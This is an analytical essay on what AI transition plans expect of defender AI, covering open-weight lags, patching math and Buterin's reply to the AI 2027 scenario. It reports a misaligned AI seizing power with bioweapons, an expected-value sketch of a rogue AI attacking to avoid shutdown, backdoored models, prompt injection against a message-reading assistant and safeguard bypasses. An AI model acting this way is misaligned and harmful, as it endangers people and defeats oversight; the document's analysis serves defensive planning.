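# What AI transition plans expect defensive AI to do

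## What are these plans, and what is defender AI?

An AI transition plan is a proposal for getting a country, or the world, through the years in which AI systems come to match or outdo people at most intellectual work. The plans are meant to protect against misuse, such as using AI to build a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and against rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Some plans would slow or stop AI development. Others assume that very capable AI is coming regardless, and rely on AI for much of the protection against these dangers. Four families of plans take the second approach, but they differ on much else, including who should have the AI.

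### The four families

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is Vitalik Buterin's program for building technologies that give defenders the advantage without handing more power to central authorities (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technology of every kind. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that delay does great harm, but thought that the direction of technology matters as much as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction.

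In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because firms and institutions change slowly, and they think people can stay in control without drastic measures. A 2024 dispute over an AI safety bill in California had brought skeptics of catastrophic risk together as a camp, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to give that camp a stronger intellectual basis.

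The best-known statement of the national-lead strategy is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) well ahead of China, and use part of that lead to make it safe. He thought people in the field had dismissed China too early, and that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them.

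The deterrence plan comes from Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They were arguing partly against a US congressional commission's suggestion of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because they thought China would not sit and wait for such a project to succeed.

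### Why a plan that lets AI spread needs a defender

Suppose a model can help an amateur take over the control system of a waterworks. One response is nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licenses for developers or a ban on releasing certain models. The other is to accept diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to many users, firms and countries, and make the waterworks harder to take over.

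Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" more narrowly, to mean the slow process by which people adopt a technology, which they distinguish from its availability. The distinction matters for defense because a hospital and an extortionist can get the same model on the same day, but the hospital then has to change how its staff work, while the extortionist probably has less to change.

The easiest way to withhold a capability is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defense, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. In their phishing example, an attacker gathers personal details from social media, picks a target inside a company, has a model write a persuasive email, and then uses the stolen passwords. The model receives only the request for a persuasive email. A marketing department might make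 the same request, so a model strict enough to refuse it would be useless to marketers.

Withholding is harder still with an open-weight model, because anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) and run it. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a paper on the open technical problems of such models that users can modify them arbitrarily and run them without oversight, and that their spread is irreversible. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, warns in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current built-in safeguards fail after dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove them.

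A developer can gain time by keeping the weights secret, though perhaps not much. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. The gap between countries may be no wider. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says most assessments suggest that China either already has models with remarkable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

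The defender's window is the time between trusted defenders gaining a capability and attackers gaining it. Alexander is fairly relaxed about an AI takeover through open-weight models, for two reasons. First, if the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, they will have the six-month window to warn people and help everyone prepare. Second, Alexander expects defense to keep the advantage after that. The argument depends mostly on the second reason, because the open models will still be there after the window closes.

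A plan that lets AI capabilities spread, or assumes they will leak, needs a defender that can limit their harmful use, but this need doesn't show that a good enough defender exists.

### Offense, defense and resilience

The difficulty of the defender's task depends on the offense–defense balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more in a given domain. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI could shift this balance in ways that are significant and hard to measure. Attackers start with a well-known advantage because, as the National Academies put it, defenders have to protect every asset all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

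Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same AI tools on their own systems first and fix what they find before anybody exploits it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that finding a flaw isn't enough because of patch lag, the time between a software fix becoming available and being installed. The lag is short for a browser such as Chrome, but it can last years or decades for critical infrastructure, because the system cannot stop running, the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business, or another component works only with the old version. They think attackers have an even larger advantage in biology, since a pathogen copies itself while people are still searching for a cure.

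I read these as compatible claims about different targets, a browser and a waterworks.

The two sides reach different conclusions, but both consider whether a technology favors offense or defense. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors offense and could cause catastrophic harm. They leave open what to do if it favors offense but could cause only local harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want to judge AI by the balance between offense and defense in each domain, but they think investment in defense can shift that balance.

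Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to address dangers in advance, while liability and resilience deal with harm that occurs. Most resilience work still happens before any harm, since nobody can build a warning system during an emergency. Resilience also includes many things unrelated to defensive software, such as a healthy press and legal protection for whistleblowers.

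### The five jobs of defender AI

A defender AI is an AI system that someone uses to prevent, detect, stop or recover from harm caused by people or other AI systems. Because the definition depends on use, the same model is a defender AI when a programmer uses it to find software flaws to fix, but not when a thief uses it to find flaws to exploit. The operator of a defender AI is the person, firm or agency that runs it and is responsible for it.

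Many defenses don't need AI. Buterin's picture of a safer world relies heavily on air filters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This encryption protects people whether or not an AI helps to install it. The plans call for AI specifically to do five jobs.

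*Hardening* means making a target difficult to attack. For example, Google has added language models to its tools for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the language models made the search for security problems more effective. A major advantage of hardening is that the defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is, or whether the attacker is human.

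*Detection* means noticing an attack, or the preparations for one. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and AI can improve the screening, but somebody still has to refuse a dangerous order. Detectors can also miss real cases and raise false alarms at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of the cases and also swamped doctors with false alarms.

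*Interception* stops an attack that is under way. An email filter does this when it catches a phishing message before an employee can open it. Missile defense is also interception, and it matters to the national-lead strategy. Aschenbrenner recalls an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every missile fired.

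*Recovery* limits the damage and gets things working again. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which, within weeks of the virus being sequenced, any modern medical facility can get open-source instructions and code for making a vaccine. Buterin doesn't give that task to an AI, but it is an obvious candidate. The AI in the story steers a user with an immune condition toward the safest restaurants. In cybersecurity, the National Academies already count remediation and incident response among the tasks AI helps with.

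The deterrence plan adds the job of *threatening or disabling an attacker*. A state might use a cyberattack to degrade a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or let the rival know that it could. The rival would see this as an attack. It counts as defense only if the rival's project was dangerous, and the state doing the sabotage judges whether it was. The job also requires knowing whom to threaten, which filtering email does not, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace. They also consider forms of sabotage that don't involve a defender AI, such as physical strikes on datacenters.

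### Who gets the AI

Not all four of these are diffusion plans, but defensive accelerationism and "AI as Normal Technology" both call for capabilities to be widely held. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good guys, or good AIs, are in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be widely available for defense and favor open model releases, with some caution.

Under the national-lead and deterrence plans, a state or alliance spreads AI within its borders and restricts it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner would tighten security at the American labs and offer China a share of the peaceful benefits only once it is clear that the United States will win. Hendrycks and colleagues want their own side to adopt AI throughout its economy and armed forces, while governments track chips and guard model weights to keep both from terrorists and small pariah states.

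This choice largely determines who the defenders are. If everyone can have the model, the defenders are software maintainers, hospitals and DNA companies, and attackers have roughly the same tools as they do. If one alliance holds the best models, the defenders are fewer and better equipped, and everyone else depends on their goodwill.

The division has exceptions on both sides. Buterin has sketched a drastic emergency restriction that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever came about, and ask policymakers to be ready to change course.

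The plans also assume different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, and think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy around the prospect of it. A defense that works well against criminals using AI tools might be of very little use against a superintelligence, so "defense" can mean quite different things in different plans.

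Some plans fall outside the four families. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a roadmap from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, that fits none of them. Another proposal, which Alexander calls "Plan C", follows the logic of a national lead but relies on companies instead of a nation. The safety-minded labs race ahead, then use their lead to make their AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that this is much the same as the openly nationalist version, since both rest on the belief that "we" are the good guys. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines public access to models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

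## What would show that defense is enough?

Anyone who counts on defender AI to get a country through the transition is making the sufficiency claim that the defenses would keep harm below a catastrophic level. People often leave this claim unstated, and it is much stronger than the claim that a defense helps. A tool that stops half of all attacks is worth having, but it isn't enough if one of the remaining attacks could poison a city's water.

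### The four conditions

A sufficiency claim about a particular danger is true only if:

1. the defense works technically, so that it stops the attack or limits the damage when people use it properly;
2. it is in place before attackers have the capability;
3. it covers enough of the targets;
4. its operators are able to act, and the law allows them to.

Researchers can show in a laboratory that an AI tool reliably finds and repairs flaws in the software that controls waterworks. But the tool does little good if it arrives a year after extortionists get a model that finds the same flaws, or if only big cities can afford it. Even where a waterworks has the tool, the engineer on duty may lack the authority to stop the pumps for an update.

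How much coverage is enough depends on the harm. A phishing campaign has mostly failed if 95 percent of companies filter it out. But if the same share of DNA companies screen orders for smallpox, a patient terrorist can still order from one that doesn't.

Operators can also run short of people. In October 2026, which some people called "Black October", a rush of critical software vulnerabilities became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, because more people and money are going into patching the internet. That may be right, but strained responders would probably have had little capacity for a second emergency.

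### Buying time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy around getting defenses in place early enough. She distinguishes two things a government might try to control: the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, and fixed capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, so only a few developers can do it, and a government can monitor them. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and misuse depends on fixed capabilities because a terrorist needs only a good enough model, not the best one.

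Toner says that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The delay may be even shorter. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models on consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less. The price of hacking tasks has also fallen quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and did about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

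To show how this affects nonproliferation, Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants but eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have been easier to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* attributes what success they have had partly to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. Even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

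Toner's alternative is to make the most of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but the bad actors can't do it yet. It resembles the defender's window but can start earlier, as soon as somebody can clearly forecast the capability. Toner thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already started in 2025, because OpenAI was saying that its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

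Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting that capability. Toner favors both, so she doesn't reject every limit on access, but she objects to a policy of trying to indefinitely keep misusable models from spreading.

Much of the work Toner wants done during the buffer doesn't involve AI. Her examples include teaching infrastructure companies about the attacks they are likely to face, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers the examples to give a rough sense of the scale of effort required.

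Toner does not claim that defense will be enough, because the buffer might be too short or the changes too hard to make. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She is also much less hopeful about using this approach against AI systems that escape human control, because people have a lot of experience with dangerous tools but none with machines smarter than themselves.

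*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. Nobody can check a claim that "defense will be enough" without knowing which capability it is about and how many people have it. A defense might cope with fifty skilled criminals who have a hacking model but fail against fifty thousand amateurs with the same one.

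Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures into those that avoid harmful uses of AI, those that defend against them, and those that remedy the harm. For a waterworks, the threat of prison might deter people from attacking, better software might keep an attacker out, and bottled water would help if one got in anyway. Most of defender AI's jobs belong to the second group, but recovery is a remedy, and threatening an attacker is an attempt to avoid the harmful use. A plan that looks weak on software might therefore still be sufficient if its police and emergency supplies are good enough.

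They also describe adaptation as a cycle, and treat resilience as a society's ability to keep carrying it out. This makes the timing condition harder to satisfy, because each new dangerous capability starts another window, and defenders who finish in time for one model have to do it again for the next.

### What happens when both sides get better

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that equal progress by attackers and defenders can still change who wins. This addresses a common worry that AI will help both sides equally, so that nothing is gained. They use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of success. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment favors the attacker at first, then favors the defender once investment is high enough,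 a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search independently, each with the same probability *p* of finding each flaw. The defender fixes every flaw she finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and she misses it, so on average he has 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. If *p* is 10 percent, he has 0.9. If AI raises *p* to 50 percent for both, he has 2.5, so the shared improvement has helped him. At 95 percent, he has only about 0.5.

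Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest such effects could help explain what happens when AI scales up existing capabilities. On this view, AI could make software less safe for some years and safer after that. It could also make some systems safer while making others less safe. A browser with a large security team is probably much further along in this shift than the control system of a small waterworks.

The toy model favors the defender in a few ways. It assumes that she can search as hard as the attacker, and that programmers don't add new flaws while she is looking. Its least realistic assumption is that finding a flaw fixes it everywhere. With *p* at 95 percent, an attacker who reaches a system that has installed none of the fixes has nine or ten flaws to choose from.

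Publishing a fix for a flaw can help attackers find it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave an open-weight model security fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks in under two days. So a better search for flaws can leave a slow organization worse off than before, even as it makes a quick one safer.

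### How long is the window?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the defender's window. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

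The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model with the first publicly available proprietary model to score as well on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch's estimates are similar, at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

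Both headline figures overstate the lag for these open models' most advanced capabilities. An attacker can start using a model on the day its weights come out, but the measured lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release, not 93. GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind on Epoch's scores when it came out in August. This is consistent with AISI's comparison of release dates, which found in mid-2026 that recent open models trailed by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

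Defenders have already been through one such window. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, announced that similarly capable models had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered it when it tested earlier open models. The count of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many systems had installed fixes by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

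The true window could be longer than these measurements suggest. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which they could share with defenders. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly. The window could also be shorter than the lag if attackers steal a closed model or trick one into helping them.

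Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to try to keep the release from adding much to what attackers could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

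So the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes with general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. The cuts probably didn't delay attackers much, because a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. This method would lengthen the window only if all the leading open-weight developers used it and made much deeper cuts.

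### A worked example

Is six and a half months enough? The answer depends on how fast operators install fixes. The following calculation shows how the conditions about timing and coverage interact. Its assumptions are:

- *Window:* 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's range for cybersecurity.
- *Fixes:* all of them are ready on the first day of the window.
- *Speed:* every two months, operators fix half of the systems that are still unpatched. This figure is for illustration and doesn't come from a measurement.
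- *Targets:* 20 critical systems, each with the same chance of still being exposed, independently of the others.

After *t* months, the share of systems still exposed is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/2, which is about 10.5 percent at 6.5 months. Although operators have fixed nearly nine systems in ten by then, the chance that all 20 critical systems are fixed is 0.895 to the power 20, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one is still exposed is about 89 percent.

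The table repeats the calculation for a three-month window, which matches Raschka's general lag, and for a 13-month window, in case public benchmarks understate the lag by half.

| Window | Share still exposed | Average number exposed, out of 20 | Chance that at least one is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 7.1 | 99.98% |
| 6.5 months | 10.5% | 2.1 | 89% |
| 13 months | 1.1% | 0.2 | 20% |

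Faster patching has the same effect as a longer window. To bring the chance that any system is still exposed below 5 percent within 6.5 months, operators would have to fix half of the remaining systems about every 23 days. With a three-month window, they would have to fix half about every 11 days. If they kept to the original pace of half every two months, they would need a window of roughly 17 months.

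Assuming a steady pace probably overstates how well defenders will do. Organizations that find updating easy do it first, and critical systems are more likely than most to be among those still waiting for updates.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the systems are exposed independently. Waterworks buy control software from the same few suppliers and hire the same contractors, so one late fix can leave many of them exposed together. In the extreme case, all 20 systems run identical software and receive the fix at the same moment. The chance that at least one is exposed after 6.5 months then falls from 89 percent to 10.5 percent, but all 20 are exposed whenever one is. The average number exposed is 2.1 in both cases, yet the extreme case is far more dangerous, because a country that can cope with losing two waterworks may not be able to cope with losing 20 in a day. The chance that at least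 one system is exposed is therefore a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, and it can be low even when that risk is serious.

Exposure also doesn't always lead to disaster. Somebody has to attack the system, and one flaw may not get them far. In the browser experiments by Ament and colleagues, the attacks on the newest versions worked only because the model combined a published fix with a second flaw that was still secret. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, the best open model tested, GLM-5.2, stalled at around step 11. The simulation has no active defenders, so a well-guarded network should be harder to attack. A waterworks may also be able to switch to manual control, or neighboring waterworks may be able to supply water while it recovers.

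Suppose, again only for illustration, that one exposed system in ten suffers a serious breach. With 20 independent systems, the chance of at least one serious breach is then about 19 percent for the 6.5-month window and 51 percent for the three-month window. Whether those odds are acceptable depends on how much harm a serious breach would do. A breach at a waterworks might disrupt one town for a week, while a single release of a contagious pathogen could be catastrophic on its own.

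## What does defensive accelerationism expect of defender AI?

Buterin wants defenses that can cope with a hacked power grid or an engineered pathogen without putting anyone in charge of the whole system. In *My techno-optimism* he complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group uses it wisely. He would rather make attacks difficult, partly because he thinks this makes it easier for places to stay free. One of his models is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

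AI had a small part in that first essay's defenses, which were mostly things like vaccines, air filters and cryptography. Buterin said these didn't yet deal with superintelligent AI. His answer to that problem was for people to merge with machines, beginning with brain–computer interfaces. In January 2025 he connected the defenses to the threat from AI by listing ways an AI might take over the world and a defensive technology against each. The AI could hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), he relied on AI to build and run much of the defense, because he was answering a scenario in which the attacker is a superintelligence.

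### Defense in four domains

Buterin divides defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each of them again.

He thinks the most underrated technology for large-scale physical defense is infrastructure that keeps working through a disaster. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he wants tools that let people live well without relying on long ones, and little of this needs AI.

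AI has more to do in biological defense. Filters, ventilation and UVC lamps, which kill germs with ultraviolet light, clean shared air. Sensors read genetic sequences in the environment and raise an alarm when they detect a virus that nobody has seen before. An ordinary PCR test can't do this because it copies only sequences its designers already know. AI is well suited to picking the dangerous sequence out of a huge number of harmless ones, though Buterin doesn't discuss this use. He also imagines an automatic pipeline from the discovery of a pathogen to instructions for adjusting people's immune systems against it.

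He separates the two digital domains by how easy it is to agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who empties a stranger's online wallet is an attacker, so stopping the thief is cyber defense. People often can't agree which political rumors are false, so dealing with rumors is information defense.

Buterin thinks that cybersecurity will end up strongly favoring defenders. In the short run, he expects an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder to find plenty of bugs. After that, like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects developers to run the same tools on each new version of a program before releasing it. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. His trend line for falling bug rates comes from a survey he had an AI research tool produce, so it isn't strong evidence. His argument doesn't depend on the trend line,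 and it is plausible for new software from a careful developer, but it is much less reassuring for a waterworks whose control software came from a company that no longer exists.

He expects bugs to survive in software where security doesn't matter much, because developers will probably use AI to write more code rather than safer code. He also expects them to survive where the hard part is working out what people want the program to do. This second exception may be larger than it seems. In The Guardian's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that AI will find a deluge of vulnerabilities in other systems of rules, as it already has in software. A tax code has no agreed specification to check it against, and legislators may leave a loophole open for years after someone points it out.

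For information defense, Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. Someone targeted by a superintelligent persuader would then have an almost equally capable analyzer to help them. An early example of such AI is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors.

This may be the hardest of the four domains for a defender AI. An attacker can measure whether a message worked by checking whether the target clicked or voted as hoped, and can train a model on the results. A defender has no such simple measure, because a persuasive message may also be true. However, Buterin says that if everything important happens within one election cycle, as in the scenario he is answering, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and a few people in companies to have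 good tools.

### Who runs it, and who pays

In this plan, individuals run their own AI, developers use AI to check their code before release, and cities and other local authorities use it for physical security. Buterin worries about the local authorities in particular. He says governments might get lazy and all depend on the American data company Palantir, or they might choose open-source, locally developed technology.

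The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that markets often undersupply safety because the people who pay for it get only part of the benefit. A café owner, for example, will probably buy too little air filtration, since a filter also protects everyone the customers meet afterward. Nielsen also points out that Buterin's first essay didn't specify what to change about the market.

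The January 2025 essay proposes several measures, including legal liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, and new ways to fund public goods. One of these is quadratic funding, a matching scheme that rewards a project for having many donors. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations would receive $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation would receive $100. Buterin concedes that the scheme easily becomes a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. That is a serious weakness for a defense budget. In deep funding, a newer scheme of his, human jurors compare a small random sample of projects and competing AI models judge the rest.

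Buterin has also used the kind of local AI he recommends, as he describes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). He ran Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on an expensive gaming laptop. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt. But it put the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 kilometers, when the true figure is 2,768, and it repeatedly failed to write a piece of specialized cryptographic code that Anthropic's Claude then got right the first time. He concludes that local AI is far from powerful enough for many of the tasks he cares about most. For those he would use stronger remote models, through methods that hide his identity and as much of his requests as possible.

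An AI that reads its owner's messages also creates a new vulnerability, because attackers can send instructions that take control of it. Buterin's software therefore lets the AI read his messages and write to him, but requires his confirmation before it writes to anyone else. When he tested this with a scam email, the model refused the first time and told him to reconsider the second time.

His general rule is that a risky action should need approval from both the person and the AI, in the hope that they fail in different ways. If each misses one scam in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one scam in a hundred gets past both. The benefit shrinks if the scams that fool people also tend to fool the AI. Ordinary scammers may not often fool both, but a superintelligent persuader would presumably try to.

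Defensive accelerationism also depends on the AI being loyal to its user. Buterin warns that a developer can train a hidden backdoor into a model, so that it serves its maker when a certain trigger appears. Downloading the weights doesn't solve this, because the user still can't see how the developer trained the model. If most people download the same model, a single backdoor exposes all of them at once. To reduce this risk, Buterin would like many groups to maintain open-source scam detectors based on different values. In his talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026), he criticized the vision of vast data centers that are all copies of the same thing. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, he also thinks that any serious project should plan from the start how to keep power from concentrating inside it.

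### Armoring the sheep

Nearly all of these defenses are forms of hardening. Buterin says defense should be more about armoring the sheep and less about hunting down the wolves. Hunting down every attacker would require someone to watch everyone, and nobody has the authority to do that in a world of rival powers. A country that tries will also alarm its neighbors, who may arm themselves in response. He also argues that a powerful rogue AI could take over a central surveillance and enforcement system and use it to attack, but would gain little from taking over an air filter.

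Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reposted Buterin's reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees that armor is better where there is a choice, but thinks that often there isn't one. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because giving everybody body armor isn't feasible. Buterin had used the same example in 2023, when he wrote that defensive technology doesn't work in all domains and that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armor. So they differ less on the principle than on whether superintelligence is more like burglary, where good locks help a lot, or more like murder. Kokotajlo thinks the best protection against a misaligned superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AI at any given time is aligned.

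### The reply to *AI 2027*

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin sets aside the question of whether superintelligence will come that soon, though he expects it later. He argues that even if it does, the attack probably wouldn't go so smoothly:

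1. The scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Yet it also has cures for cancer and aging arriving by 2029, so defensive technology ought to improve enormously too.
2. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then.
3. With those in place, a pathogen would spread more slowly and would probably set off alarms before it reached everyone.
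4. An attack that is likely to fail at least partly is a bad bet for an AI that already has a powerful position, so it might never attack.

The argument doesn't require people to win a war against a superintelligence. Buterin says a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did. He also says the biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), but he thinks neither would give the attacker a sudden, clean victory.

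The last step depends on how much the AI has to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0.2, and peace 0.9. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 87.5 percent, so modest defenses might well deter it. If people have become suspicious and are about to shut it down, so that peace is worth only 0.3, it gains by attacking at any chance of success above 12.5 percent, and the same defenses may do very little to deter it.

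Buterin says the defenses will work at a large scale only if three conditions hold. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run the world's physical security, and they can't all be controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everybody's defenses at once. It must also not control people's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on what governments do over the next few years. He is more hopeful than most about the other two because of his views on secure software and loyal local AI.

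If the three preconditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time. But they are almost certainly not independent. If every city bought its security from one AI company, a flaw in that company's AI might make cities lose control of their police, networks and news at once. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether cities choose different suppliers, which doesn't require superintelligent AI.

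This is in some tension with what Buterin wrote in 2023, when he worried that a balance among many AIs, with none far more powerful than the rest, would be inherently unstable. He was drawing on his experience with Ethereum, where people worked hard to stop any one program from running most of the network and got the leading program's share down from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. He also feared that the strongest AI might pull ahead very quickly by improving itself. The 2025 reply needs the second-strongest AI to keep up, and Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He concludes that racing to build a single dominant AI is dangerous, even if its builders mean well.

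### Does the disease arithmetic work?

The most concrete numbers in the reply concern airborne disease. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system of the airways could cut it by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 for the whole package and says it would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

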